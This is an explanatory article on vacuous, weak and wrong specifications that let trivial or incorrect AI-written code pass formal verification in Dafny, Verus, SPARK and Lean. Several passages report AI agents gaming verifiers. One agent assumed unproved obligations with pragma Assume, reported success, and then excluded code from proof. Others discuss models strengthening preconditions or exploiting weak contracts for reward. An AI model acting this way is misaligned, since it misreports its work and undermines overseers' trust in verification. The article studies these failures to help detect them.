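# Vacuous and trivially satisfiable specifications in AI-written verified code

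## What a program verifier checks

A program verifier tries to prove that code meets a formal specification on every input the specification allows. Testing compares the code's outputs with the expected ones on some inputs, which leaves its behavior on the others uncertain. For most of the history of verifiers, only a small group of specialists used them, because someone had to write the proofs by hand. Large language models can now write a program and its proof together, and many people hope that a machine-checked proof will let them accept AI-written code without reading it.

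A proof shows only that the code meets its specification. If no input satisfies the specification's assumptions, the verifier will accept any code. If the guarantee is too loose, a wrong program can meet it, even one that always returns the same constant. In both cases the verifier has worked correctly and the proof is valid, but it doesn't show that the program does what the user wanted.

### Contracts

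A specification, or contract, has two parts. The *precondition* is a condition on the input that the program may assume. The *postcondition* relates input to output, and the program must guarantee it. With P for the precondition, C for the program and Q for the postcondition, the standard notation is

{P} C {Q}

which reads: if P is true when C starts, then Q is true when C finishes. Computer scientists call this a Hoare triple. Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), put the braces around the program instead, but the meaning is the same.

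The triple guarantees nothing for inputs that violate P, so the program may crash or return garbage on them. Hoare's version also doesn't guarantee that the program finishes. His worked example divides x by y through repeated subtraction, with no precondition. When y is zero, the loop runs forever, but the triple is still true because the program never produces a result that violates Q. Hoare noted that the property he had proved was necessary but not sufficient for correctness. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, closes this gap by also requiring a proof of termination.

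By one of Hoare's rules, if {P} C {Q} holds, it still holds when P is replaced with a stricter condition, or Q with a looser one that follows from it. A contract therefore becomes easier to satisfy as its precondition gets stricter or its postcondition gets looser. If P is never true or Q is always true, the contract holds no matter what the program computes.

### The maximum of a sequence

Take a small task: return the maximum of a nonempty sequence of integers s. Dafny marks preconditions with `requires` and postconditions with `ensures`, and writes |s| for the length of s. A full contract and a correct program look like this:

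```
method Max(s: seq<int>) returns (r: int)
  requires |s| > 0
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |s| ==> s[i] <= r
  ensures r in s
{
  r := s[0];
  var k := 1;
  while k < |s|
    invariant 1 <= k <= |s|
    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < k ==> s[i] <= r
    invariant r in s
  {
    if s[k] > r { r := s[k]; }
    k := k + 1;
  }
}
```

The precondition is that s is nonempty. The postcondition has two clauses: r is at least every element, and r occurs in s. Together they leave exactly one possible answer. Suppose r and r′ both satisfy them. Since r occurs in s and r′ is at least every element, r ≤ r′; by the same argument with the roles swapped, r′ ≤ r. So the two are equal. Debian's *maximum.dfy*, an example file that the Linux distribution Debian ships with Dafny, has the same contract, and a lemma in the file proves this uniqueness. (The file's opening comment calls the two clauses preconditions.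 They are postconditions, and the slip does no harm, because Dafny ignores comments.)

When Dafny accepts this program, it has proved that for every nonempty sequence of integers, the method terminates, never reads outside the sequence, and returns the maximum. The proof does not cover empty sequences or the method's speed.

### From contract to proof obligations

Dafny checks a method against its contract without running the code. It translates both into logical formulas called *proof obligations*, which the verifier must prove before it accepts the program. According to Dafny's reference manual, Boogie, an intermediate language and tool, generates the formulas, and Z3, an automatic solver, tries to prove them.

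The basic formula is

P ⇒ wp(C, Q)

where wp(C, Q), the *weakest precondition*, is the least demanding condition on the starting state that guarantees Q after C. For an assignment it is a matter of substitution. If "r occurs in s" is to be true after `r := s[0]`, then "s[0] occurs in s" must be true before it, and that follows from s being nonempty. For a sequence of statements the tool works backwards, one statement at a time.

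Loops break this scheme, because nobody knows in advance how many times the body will run. The author of the proof therefore supplies *invariants*, conditions that hold before and after every pass. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, walks through the resulting obligations for a loop that adds up the first n integers. For the maximum they come out as follows:

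- The invariants hold on entry. With k = 1 and r = s[0], the value r is at least the first element and occurs in s.
- Each pass preserves them. If r is the maximum of the first k elements, then after the comparison with s[k] it is the maximum of the first k + 1.
- On exit they imply the postcondition. The loop stops when k ≥ |s|, the first invariant gives k ≤ |s|, so k = |s|, and "at least the first k elements" has become "at least every element".

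Dafny also automatically checks that the positions 0 and k lie inside the sequence and that |s| − k shrinks on every pass, so the loop must end.

For each obligation, the solver looks for values that make the assumptions true and the conclusion false. If it can show that none exist, the obligation holds. If it finds some, or can't determine whether any exist, Dafny reports an error. Dafny can therefore reject a correct program. Without the invariant `r in s`, for example, the method computes the same result, but Dafny can no longer prove that the result occurs in the sequence. Much of the work of verification is finding invariants like this one.

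The result also depends on what the solver may assume. Dafny's documentation lists the facts available in a proof: the method's own `requires` clauses, the loop invariants at the start of each iteration, the `ensures` clauses of any method just called, and the content of any `assume` statement. Dafny checks most of these elsewhere. It proves the invariants separately, proves a called method's postcondition when it checks that method, and checks a precondition wherever verified code calls the method. But if no code calls a method yet, no one has had to establish its precondition. Dafny also accepts the content of an `assume` statement without proof.

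Other verifiers differ mainly in the programming language they support and in how much they automate. Verus applies the same solver-based method to Rust, a widely used systems language. *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025) describes Verus as "heavily inspired by Dafny".

SPARK is a subset of Ada for high-integrity software. Its tool GNATprove generates proof obligations to rule out run-time errors such as overflow, even where the programmer has written no contract. Lean is an interactive theorem prover in which the user states correctness as a theorem and builds the proof step by step, and a small trusted kernel checks the proof.

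### Who writes what

Before language models, formal verification was rare because proofs took so much work. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) gives the example of seL4, an operating-system kernel of 8,700 lines of C whose proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle. Kleppmann expected AI to remove that work. People would state the properties they want, a model would write the code and a proof, and nobody would need to read the code, much as nobody reads the machine code a compiler produces. It would not matter if the model made things up, because the checker would reject any invalid proof and the model would have to try again.

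*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested off-the-shelf models on vericoding, which means writing code and a proof from a formal specification. The models succeeded on 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that the company's model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

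In vericoding, a person supplies the specification, or at least the model receives it ready-made. Often, though, the person only approves it. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents build a collection of security software in SPARK, and GNATprove discharged 49,280 proof obligations for it. The human supervisor gave directions and reviewed the specifications but wrote no code, contracts or proof steps, except for one hash map with human-written code and contracts.

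The verifier's acceptance takes the place of reading the code, so confidence in the code depends entirely on the specification. A reviewer who sees only the word "verified" will miss a function that returns 0 for every sequence, which a reviewer reading the code would notice regardless of the contract. Dafny's beginners' guide states that the proof shows the code matches the annotations, assuming that the annotations are correct. Kleppmann also expected the difficulty to move to the specification, and he considered this progress because writing a specification is far easier than writing a proof.

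Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, worries that experts can no longer review all the software described as "formally verified". When researchers used to announce a verified compiler or kernel, readers assumed with good reason that the properties were not vacuous or trivial, because the work was slow, reputations depended on it, and other experts reviewed it and built on it. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the volume of such software perhaps a thousandfold, and wants people to name the properties they have verified instead of using the phrase. That seems right, because the verifier did not check the choice of properties, and readers can't judge that choice if they are told only that the software is "verified".

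### Four ways an accepted program can disappoint

A contract is *vacuous* when it holds even though part of it has no effect on the result. If a typing error turned |s| > 0 into |s| < 0 in the precondition for the maximum, every method body would pass, because no sequence has negative length. A missing postcondition has a similar effect. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dafny file for this same task that defines a strong predicate for the correct maximum but never uses it in an `ensures` clause. Dafny still checks termination and bounds, but the method may return any number.

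A *weak* specification constrains the program but still allows outputs that the user would reject. In another example from Vempaty and colleagues, the postcondition requires only that the result be at least zero, so a method that returns 0 for [5, 3, 7] passes. Real cases are harder to spot. In Philipp's project, the agent swapped two fields in the formula that derives session keys for SSH, the protocol for secure remote login. GNATprove proved every obligation and the opening handshake worked, but the first encrypted packet failed against OpenSSH, an independent implementation. Nobody had specified the order of the fields, so no obligation covered it.

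A contract can also be satisfiable and exacting and still state the *wrong requirement*. If the contract for the maximum has `s[i] >= r` instead of `s[i] <= r`, it describes the minimum, completely and without contradiction. Such a contract rejects the program the user wanted, whereas a merely weak contract would still accept it. Actual defects are not always so easy to classify. An encoding routine for FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme with several parameter sets, packed two bits into each coefficient, which is right for the smallest set but wrong for the larger ones. Philipp classifies this as "a correct proof of a wrong specification", but the proofs for that module covered only run-time errors, so by the test above its contract was weak.

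The last kind of failure is a fault in the proof, and it can occur even when the contract is perfect. If the body of `Max` begins with `assume false`, the solver can treat a contradiction as fact and derive anything from it, including the full postcondition. Lean's `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof, has a similar effect. Philipp's agent used SPARK's equivalent, `pragma Assume`, when it could not prove some obligations in a post-quantum encryption module. It assumed them and reported success, but a human reviewer caught it. After Philipp forbade the practice, the agent began to exclude stretches of code from proof, which SPARK permits for legitimate reasons such as network access. Catching this requires an *integrity audit*, which checks that the submitted program kept the given specification and proved its obligations instead of assuming them. Bursuc and colleagues' benchmark includes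 an audit that searches each submission for known ways of bypassing the proof.

### The verifier as a source of reward

Verifiers also help to train the models that write the code. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. For verified code, the reward can be as simple as 1 if the verifier accepts program C against the contract (P, Q) and 0 if it does not. Tan calls verifiers an ideal reward signal because their feedback is automatic and deterministic and needs no human labels, but also warns that acceptance alone is not enough. The reward depends on P, C and Q, and the user's intention affects it only through P and Q. If a contract for the maximum allows both the program above and one that returns a constant, both receive the same reward, even though the constant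 program is easier to write.

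## Preconditions that no input satisfies

A precondition P is unsatisfiable when no input x makes P(x) true, as with the mistyped clause |s| < 0. A Hoare triple only constrains executions that start in a state where P holds, so any function body verifies under such a precondition, and a better solver would not help.

### Why every program verifies

*Hoare Logic, Part I*, a chapter of the textbook *Software Foundations* written for the proof assistant Rocq, defines the triple {P} C {Q} to mean that if P holds in a program state st and C takes st to st′, then Q holds in st′. If no state satisfies P, the triple is true for every C and Q.

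1. Take any st and st′ such that C, started in st, finishes in st′.
2. It remains to prove "if P holds in st, then Q holds in st′".
3. P does not hold in st, because it holds nowhere.
4. An "if … then" statement is false only when its premise is true and its conclusion false. Here the premise is false, so the statement is true.

No step of the proof depends on the program C or the postcondition Q, so the result holds for any choice of either, even if Q is "1 = 2". The textbook includes the proof as an optional one-star exercise.

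When no input satisfies the precondition P, a solver cannot find a counterexample to P ⇒ wp(C, Q), so the proof succeeds. Dafny also assumes the precondition when it checks bounds and termination, so those checks pass too, and the body only has to parse and type-check.

Contradictions usually come from clauses that look sensible separately. The following method should put x at position i of an empty sequence:

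```
method InsertFirst(a: seq<int>, i: int, x: int) returns (b: seq<int>)
  requires |a| == 0
  requires 0 <= i < |a|
  ensures b == a[..i] + [x] + a[i..]
{
  b := [];
}
```

One clause of the precondition requires the sequence `a` to be empty, and the other is the usual requirement that the position `i` be in range. Since |a| = 0, the range condition becomes 0 <= i < 0, which no integer satisfies. Dafny therefore accepts a body that discards the element `x`. If the condition used `i <= |a|` instead of `i < |a|`, the input i = 0 would be allowed, the postcondition would require b = [x], and Dafny would reject the same body.

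In 2018 Sebastian Götte, a user of the C verification platform Frama-C, ran into a less obvious contradiction. His precondition required a structure and its own field to occupy separate memory, which is impossible because the field lies inside the structure. Frama-C's WP plug-in then proved the postcondition 1 == 2. Baudin (2018) replied in *WP*, a thread on the project's mailing list, that the plug-in could not yet check for such contradictions. Cok (2018) wrote in the same thread that they were common enough for OpenJML, a verifier for Java, to check for them after every successful proof.

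Outright contradictions seem to be rare in contracts written by language models. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VerusEval*, ran several models and generation workflows on 762 small tasks and examined 7,081 results that Verus had accepted. In about 0.1% of them, Verus could prove that the precondition was false for every input. The true share may be higher, since Verus can fail to prove a precondition false even when no input satisfies it. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) describes model-written Rocq specifications that compiled but contained contradictions, which were found only when the specifications were checked against concrete test cases.

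### Contradictions with the rest of the file

A precondition can be satisfiable on its own but contradict something elsewhere. Suppose a method requires `Total(a) < 0`, but an axiom, which the verifier accepts without proof, guarantees that `Total(a)` is never negative. No input can satisfy both, so the verifier accepts any method body. A lemma without a proof acts as an axiom, so it can also introduce a contradiction. A proved lemma can't introduce a new one because it only states what the definitions already imply.

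Type invariants, the conditions that every value of a type must meet, can have the same effect. If no value meets the invariant, every method that assumes the invariant passes verification. Ledru's (2013) course on JML, Java's contract language, therefore includes a proof obligation that at least one state satisfies the class invariant.

The best documented case comes from requirements engineering, before there is a program to verify. In *Vacuous Real-time Requirements*, Post, Hoenicke and Podelski (2011) formalized the requirements of ten automotive software components at Bosch. One component required regeneration to begin within a millisecond if the accelerator pedal was at 0 and the driver was braking. Another requirement gave the pedal's range as "between 0 and 100", which they formalized as excluding the endpoints. The pedal could then never be at 0, so the regeneration requirement never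 applied.

Engineers had reviewed these requirements and missed the problem. Post and colleagues point out that the range was ambiguous, that reviewers tend to resolve ambiguities without noticing them, and that more than 60 other requirements separated the two requirements. After their tool flagged the rule, finding and fixing the mistake took about half an hour. The tool showed that eight of the other components had no such defect and ran out of memory on the ninth.

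Their definition is useful for contracts too. A requirement φ is vacuous in a set Φ if some simpler requirement φ′ is equivalent to it whenever Φ holds:

Φ ⇒ (φ ⇔ φ′)

When the pedal is never at 0, the rule is equivalent to a shorter one that only forbids braking with the pedal at 0, and the part about regeneration has no effect. Many systems still satisfy the whole set of requirements, so a consistency check would have passed.

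A postcondition clause can also be vacuous when the contract's precondition is satisfiable. For example, if the contract for the maximum, which requires `|s| > 0`, also included `ensures |s| == 0 ==> r == 0`, the new clause would never apply, and deleting it would change nothing. But whoever wrote it presumably expected the method to handle empty sequences, which the precondition excludes.

### Satisfiable preconditions that still cover too little

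Sometimes inputs that satisfy a precondition exist, but the program never produces one. For example, a method might require a version 3 message in a system that only creates version 2 messages. A verified caller can guard the call with `if version == 3`, and verification succeeds although the call never runs. The proof shows that the method would handle a version 3 message correctly, but this guarantee doesn't apply to anything the system currently does. The counterpart in temporal logic is antecedent failure, as when "every request is eventually followed by a grant" holds in a design that never makes requests.

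Nothing in the method's own file reveals this, since it depends on the rest of the system. The reverse problem, where real inputs arrive and the precondition shuts them out, is visible in the contract if the reader knows what the user wanted:

```
method Max(s: seq<int>) returns (r: int)
  requires |s| == 1
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |s| ==> s[i] <= r
  ensures r in s
{
  r := s[0];
}
```

The postcondition fully specifies the maximum. With one element, the only position is 0, so the first clause reduces to s[0] <= s[0], and s[0] occurs in s. The proof is sound, and the precondition is satisfiable, for example by [7]. On [3, 7] the method returns 3, which the contract permits because it covers only sequences of length one. By Hoare's rule for strengthening preconditions, a correct program stays correct under `|s| == 1`, but programs that are correct only for one-element sequences also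 satisfy the contract.

*Spec-Harness* (2026) calls a precondition pre-correct if it admits every valid input in a test suite, and notes that an overly strict one removes inputs "from the postcondition's reach". Someone must still decide which inputs are valid. Cousot, Cousot and colleagues (2013) give a criterion that depends less on that judgment. A precondition is *sufficient* if the program is correct whenever it holds, and *necessary* if the program always goes wrong when it is violated. They argue that inferring sufficient preconditions burdens callers too much. For the body `r := s[0]`, the condition |s| = 1 is sufficient but not necessary, because the method is also correct on [7, 3]. The condition |s| > 0 is necessary, because the method always fails on an empty sequence, which has no s[0].

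Over-strong preconditions are probably much more common than contradictory ones. For each accepted contract, Wang and colleagues used Verus to try to prove that the generated precondition admits every input admitted by a reference contract for the same task. By their percentages, the proof failed for about 610 of the 7,081 accepted results, or 9%, while 0.1% had a provably false precondition. Some of those failures may be due to the prover's limits or a faulty reference, so 9% isn't a defect rate. Concrete inputs are good at exposing over-strong preconditions. When the researchers deliberately tightened 394 preconditions, correct input–output pairs from their test suites caught 391.

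### Contracts that no program can meet

The opposite defect arises when P admits an input for which no output satisfies Q. Delete `requires |s| > 0` from the correct contract for the maximum, and the empty sequence becomes a legal input. The postcondition still requires r to occur in s, and nothing occurs in an empty sequence. No program that terminates can comply. A contract avoids this defect if

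for every x, P(x) ⇒ there is a y with Q(x, y)

*A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, by Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues, discusses the corresponding check for systems that respond to an environment. This check, called *realizability*, requires that at least one system satisfy the specification. A specification with a contradictory precondition can still pass. If P is never true, the formula above holds for the same reason that every program verifies, so a separate check must establish that some x satisfies P.

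An impossible contract makes the proof fail. Whatever the body returns on the empty sequence violates Q, so the obligation has a real counterexample, and a sound verifier cannot accept the program. An unsatisfiable precondition, by contrast, leaves no counterexample. The failed proof of an impossible contract can still take a long time to diagnose, because a missing invariant or a bug in the code produces much the same error, and a model may rewrite the proof many times before anyone suspects the contract.

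*Verus-SpecGym* (2026) tests models on turning programming problems into Verus specifications. One problem guarantees that at least n − 1 of n given rectangles share a common point, and the program must find such a point. GPT-5.3 Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro left this guarantee out of the precondition, so for some inputs no such point exists, and any later attempt at verification would fail.

The warning disappears if the method has no body yet. Dafny's *proof dependencies* (2023) describes a method `Find` that searches a sequence between two positions and guarantees `start < i < end`. Its precondition is satisfiable, but a caller passes 0 and 1, and no integer lies strictly between them. Dafny has no implementation to check, so it assumes the guarantee holds. That assumption is a contradiction, from which Dafny can prove a false assertion in the caller. This can easily happen when a person or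 a model writes the contracts first and the code later.

### Whether callers catch the mistake

In a fully verified project, a contradictory precondition is largely harmless because every caller has to prove it. At a call `Max(t)`, the verifier must show A ⇒ P(t), where A is everything known at that point. If P is never true, this can hold only when A is itself contradictory, which in a sound file means that the call can never run. The verifier therefore reports an error at any call that can run. The same check exposes the precondition `|s| == 1` as soon as verified code passes a sequence that might be longer.

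Even at a call site, the error from an unsatisfiable precondition is easy to misread or to move. In *Feature or bug?*, Melquiond (2009) explained that several provers had "proved" 0 <= −1 for a call because earlier preconditions and postconditions had already put that false statement among the hypotheses. A later call can therefore appear correct because of an earlier problem. A caller that cannot prove an unsatisfiable precondition P can also add P to its own `requires` clauses. The caller then verifies, and its own callers must prove P. An agent told to remove the errors could repeat this step up the call chain until it reached a function that no verified code calls.

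A call site can expose an unsatisfiable precondition only if the caller is verified too. A program's entry point has no verified caller, nor does a library function called from unverified code. The compiled code normally does not test the precondition either, so the function runs on inputs the proof never covered. Götte noted that WP would have caught his contradiction at a call site, but that on a file containing only the function it would print something like "Proved goals 99/99". Moy, an engineer at SPARK's developer AdaCore, reported in *WP* (2018) that customers had asked for warnings about inconsistent preconditions, which suggests that call sites were not enough for them.

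Many benchmark and training tasks consist of a single function with no caller, so a contradictory precondition can go unnoticed. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that a model can cheat a verifier by strengthening a precondition to exclude difficult inputs, and they reject any submission that changes the given contract. This stops the model from adding a contradiction, but if the task already contains one, any code that compiles would earn the reward for a complete proof. Larger contracts leave more room for accidental contradictions. The median specification has one precondition and 16 lines in DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs, and four preconditions and 117 lines in SWE-Proof, which models changes to real Python projects.

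Wang and colleagues flagged 61 of their 762 reference contracts as suspicious and had them reviewed. Six appeared to be vacuous, either admitting no input or placing no constraint on the output, and Verus had accepted all six.

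## Postconditions that trivial or wrong programs satisfy

A contract that admits every sensible input can still accept a useless program if its postcondition rules out too few outputs. For a fixed precondition P, a contract with postcondition Q permits the input–output pairs (x, y) for which P(x) and Q(x, y) both hold. One postcondition is stronger than another if its permitted pairs are a proper subset of the other's. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to one input at a time, using the set of outputs that the postcondition admits for each x.

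### From no postcondition to one that constrains too little

The weakest contract has no `ensures` clause and permits every output.

A tautology, a formula that is always true, has the same effect. `ensures true` and `ensures r == r` are easy to spot. This attempt to require that r occur in s is harder:

```
ensures exists i :: 0 <= i < |s| ==> s[i] == r
```

When i = −1, the range condition is false, so the implication is true for any s and r. The author should have written `&&` instead of `==>`. This mistake is common enough that Dafny warns about it. Similar mistakes occur in Lean. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audited the 161 human-written reference contracts of *CLEVER* (2025), a Lean benchmark for verified code, and found arguable errors in 80 of them. Two contained what the paper calls a trivial existential. One example of the pattern requires that some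 rational number v satisfy |v − n| = 0, which v = n always does.

A postcondition can also be trivial because the predicate it names is a tautology. Vempaty and colleagues built a check that a postcondition refers to a predicate from the specification file, and they point out that a predicate defined as `true` would pass it.

Some postconditions only repeat what the precondition guarantees. If the contract for the maximum had `ensures |s| > 0` as its only postcondition, it would permit any result, because the precondition already requires this and the method cannot change s. Types can also make a clause redundant. If r is a `nat`, Dafny's type for nonnegative integers, `r >= 0` excludes nothing, although it would exclude negative answers if r were an `int`.

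A missing postcondition, one that is a tautology and one that only repeats the precondition are equally weak, because each permits every output for every allowed input. They differ only in how easily a reader notices the problem.

Postconditions that exclude some wrong outputs but not enough seem to be much more common than trivial ones, at least in model-written contracts. *Re:Form* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for Dafny, found that 60 of the model failures it analyzed (52%) involved weak specifications and only four (3.5%) involved trivial ones. Three of those four had `ensures true`, and the other equated a term with itself. The same model can get a contract right on one attempt and wrong on another. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) shows a weak, an overly strong and a correct postcondition that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote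 in different attempts.

Often the specification is missing a rule. In an example from *VERINA* (2025), another Lean benchmark, OpenAI's o4-mini left out a ban on leading zeros. Other specifications include the rule but make it too weak. One problem in *Verus-SpecGym* calls for pairs of numbers with no common factor greater than 1. The contract by GPT-5.3 Codex required only that the two numbers not both be even, so it accepted (3, 6). This condition still rejects nearly two thirds of the wrong pairs, since about 39% of random pairs of large numbers share a factor greater than 1, and in 25% both numbers are even.

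Experts write weak contracts too. Silva and colleagues describe a 2017 study in which Fonseca and colleagues examined IronFleet, a distributed system that its developers had verified in Dafny. The specification of its replicated state machine did not require each request to take effect exactly once, although the implementation ensured this. Fonseca's team disabled the removal of duplicate requests with a small patch, and the system still verified.

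### Twenty-seven pairs

If the maximum task is limited to sequences of length 2, with elements and outputs from {0, 1, 2}, there are 9 possible sequences and 3 possible outputs, which makes 27 input-output pairs. Each sequence has one maximum, so 9 pairs are correct and 18 are wrong.

On its own, the clause "r is at least every element" permits 3 + 6 + 5 = 14 input-output pairs. The sequence [0, 0] has maximum 0 and allows 3 outputs, the three sequences with maximum 1 allow 2 outputs each, and the remaining five have maximum 2 and allow 1 each.

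The postcondition "r occurs in s" allows 1 output for each of the three sequences that repeat a single element, and 2 for each of the other six, which contain two different elements. That gives 3 + 12 = 15 pairs.

| Postcondition | Pairs permitted | Wrong pairs rejected | A program that meets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or a tautology | 27 | 0 of 18 | Any program that returns 0, 1 or 2 |
| r is at least every element | 14 | 13 of 18 | Return 2 |
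| r occurs in s | 15 | 12 of 18 | Return s[0] |
| Both clauses | 9 | 18 of 18 | Return the maximum |

Neither clause is stronger than the other, even though one permits 14 input-output pairs and the other 15. Only the first permits the output 1 for [0, 0], and only the second permits 0 for [0, 1]. Requiring both leaves exactly the 9 correct pairs.

The postcondition "at least every element" rejects 13 of the 18 wrong pairs (72%), yet a program that always returns 2 satisfies it on every input and gives the wrong answer for 4 of the 9 sequences. A postcondition can reject most wrong outputs and still have a trivial solution, because a program needs only one permitted output per input, and those outputs may be easy to produce without doing the task.

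*Spec-Harness* gives a more extreme example. The Java method `changeCase` should swap the case of a letter and leave other characters unchanged. A model wrote a contract that requires a lowercase letter to become some character from 'A' to 'Z' and allows any result for every other input. A method that always returns 'A' meets this contract, even though the contract rejects 65,510 of the 65,535 possible wrong answers for a lowercase letter (a Java `char` has 65,536 possible values).

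This suggests a simple test for a contract. It has a *constant solution* if

there is a c such that, for every x, P(x) ⇒ Q(x, c)

The same c has to work for every allowed input. If one exists, a program can ignore its input and still pass verification.

One can test a particular c by replacing the method's body with `r := c` and running the verifier. Silva and colleagues' tool includes a version of this test that sets the outputs to default values. They ran the tool on a random sample of 491 methods from VeriEquivBench, a benchmark of LeetCode problems that a language model translated into Dafny. For 431 of these methods, the contract permits more than one output on some input. The default-value body alone was enough to show this for 69% of the 431.

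One contract that the benchmark had labeled strong is for a method that computes how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step exceeds a given distance. Its only postcondition is `result >= 0`, so the body `result := 0` verifies, even though the right answer for a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1 is 462.

In the 27-pair example, setting c to 2 exposes "at least every element", but a default of 0 would not. The result also depends on the range of values. Dafny's `int` has no upper limit, so no constant is at least every element of every sequence, but with 32-bit integers the constant 2,147,483,647 works. The test also misses trivial programs that use their input. No constant always satisfies "r occurs in s", since no value occurs in both [0, 0] and [1, 1], but `return s[0]` satisfies it and is just as trivial as returning a constant.

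### Degenerate implementations

The best-known example is a sorting contract that requires an ordered result but not the original elements:

```
method Sort(a: array<int>)
  modifies a
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < a.Length ==> a[i] <= a[j]
{
  for k := 0 to a.Length
    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < k ==> a[i] == 0
  {
    a[k] := 0;
  }
}
```

If a sorting method's postcondition requires only that the array be in order, a method that overwrites the array with zeros satisfies it. The missing clause is `ensures multiset(a[..]) == multiset(old(a[..]))`, which requires the array to contain the same elements as before, each the same number of times. People do forget this requirement. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay that recommends stating general properties of AI-written code, gives as an example a property test for sorting that checks only the order, so a function that returns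 an empty list passes. The essay presents this test as an improvement on two ordinary tests with fixed inputs and outputs, either of which would have caught the empty list.

A contract can also mention every relevant idea and still combine them wrongly. Bursuc and colleagues describe a task, taken from CLEVER, to sort a list and remove duplicates. The contract requires the result to be sorted and says of every x:

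x ∈ result ⇔ (x ∈ l and x occurs exactly once in result)

A language model wrote a program that returns the empty list for every input, and Lean accepted the proof. When the result is empty, the left side is false for every x, and the right side is also false because x occurs zero times in the result. More generally, the contract permits any sorted, duplicate-free selection from the elements of l. The task file's example, [5, 3, 5, 2, 3, 3, 9, 0, 123], has six distinct elements, so the contract permits 2⁶ = 64 outputs, only one of which is right. The fix is to state separately that the result has the same elements as l and that no element occurs twice.

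In Lean, a missing pair of parentheses can have a similar result. Suppose an author wants the output to have length n and each element to equal f(i), and writes:

```
∀ i, result.length = n ∧ i < n → result[i]! = f i
```

Lean groups the "and" before the arrow, so the condition requires the element to be right only if the length is n and i is in range. The empty list meets this condition for every n, because its length is not n when n is positive, and no i is in range when n is 0. Sosso and colleagues found precedence mistakes in 12 of CLEVER's reference contracts.

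Other contracts constrain the shape of the output but not its content. Bursuc and colleagues give the example of a contract for convolution, a signal-processing operation that combines two lists into a third. The contract specifies only the length of the result, so a list of zeros of that length satisfies it.

Error values offer another way out. A search method needs some way to report that it found nothing, and −1 is a common choice:

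```
method Find(s: seq<int>, x: int) returns (r: int)
  ensures r == -1 || (0 <= r < |s| && s[r] == x)
{
  r := -1;
}
```

The contract rejects every wrong position but always permits the error value −1, so a method can satisfy it without searching. Adding `ensures r == -1 ==> x !in s` fixes this by allowing −1 only when x is absent.

A postcondition can specify exactly when a program returns an error value and still accept wrong programs if that requirement is only one side of an "or". Sosso and colleagues found three CLEVER contracts in which one side of an "or" is trivial to satisfy, often of the form "the result is `none` exactly when the list is empty". A program satisfies that side if it returns `none` for the empty list and an arbitrary value other than `none` for every other list, so the requirements on the other side have no effect.

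If the verifier does not require termination, `while true {}` meets every postcondition, even `ensures false`, for the same reason that Hoare's division program meets its contract when y is zero. Dafny rejects the loop by default, but a method can opt out of the termination check with `decreases *`, so a reviewer should look for that clause as well as the postconditions. Lean requires ordinary function definitions to terminate. CLEVER's contracts still include a clause with the comment "program termination", but every Lean function satisfies it because it only requires that some result equal the function's output.

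The last shortcut is to call a function that the specification itself uses to define the right answer. In another task from Bursuc and colleagues, the program must count the multiples of x between a and b. The specification file contains a function that computes this number, and the contract requires

```
ensures count == CountDivisibleInRange(a, b, x)
```

The body can be a single call to `CountDivisibleInRange`, the function used in the postcondition. The output is right as long as the function is right, so the postcondition is not weak. But the proof no longer checks the program against an independent definition of the task. If the function had an off-by-one error, the program would reproduce it and still verify. The function may also be far too slow to run if it was written for clarity.

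The shortcut is a bigger problem for a benchmark, because a model can pass without devising an algorithm. Dafny lets authors mark a function as `ghost` so that compiled code cannot call it. Bursuc and colleagues use this but call it only a partial remedy; a model can copy the definition into an ordinary function. *CLEVER* goes further and writes its contracts as logical statements that Lean cannot evaluate. For example, the contract for a Fibonacci-like sequence defines a relation between n and the nth number, and the model has to find a way to compute that number.

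*How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* calls that rule overly restrictive outside code-synthesis benchmarks. About 40% of its human-written Rocq contracts use recursive functions. Rewriting the contracts without these functions made them longer and harder to read, and a model completed fewer proofs about them. For someone who only wants correct code, a short executable definition that a reviewer can understand is probably worth the risk of copying.

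### When a loose contract is what the user wants

A contract that permits several outputs may be right. Suppose it requires a shortest path from A to D, and A–B–D and A–C–D are both shortest. The contract permits either one, and either works for a user who just wants to reach D quickly. A tie-breaking rule would make the answer unique but would reject good programs for no benefit.

Silva and colleagues would classify the shortest-path contract as weak. They call a contract strong only if it permits exactly one output for each allowed input. They chose this definition because a tool can check it without knowing what the user intended, but they acknowledge that it does not test whether the contract matches that intention. If a contract permits two outputs for the same input, this proves that it misses the user's intention only when the task has a single right answer. They also found a contract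 in one benchmark that permitted only one answer, which was not the one the task description called for.

Permitting several outputs is intended freedom if the user would accept all of them, and weakness if not. The same contract can therefore be weak for one user and fine for another. Someone who wants to reserve enough space for any element of s needs a number at least as large as every element, and can accept all 14 pairs in the small example. Always returning 2 wastes space but is acceptable. For someone who wants the maximum, 5 of those pairs are wrong. A constant solution is therefore a reason to question a contract, but does not by itself prove a defect.

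Task descriptions often don't settle what the user would accept. For 13 of CLEVER's problems, Sosso and colleagues concluded that the reference contract and the models' contracts differed because they followed different but defensible readings of the description. Of the 142 differences they classified, 37 concerned conditions on the output, such as whether the order of a list matters. If a description asks for "the elements that occur twice", a contract that permits any order may reflect a deliberate choice or an oversight, and only the user can say which.

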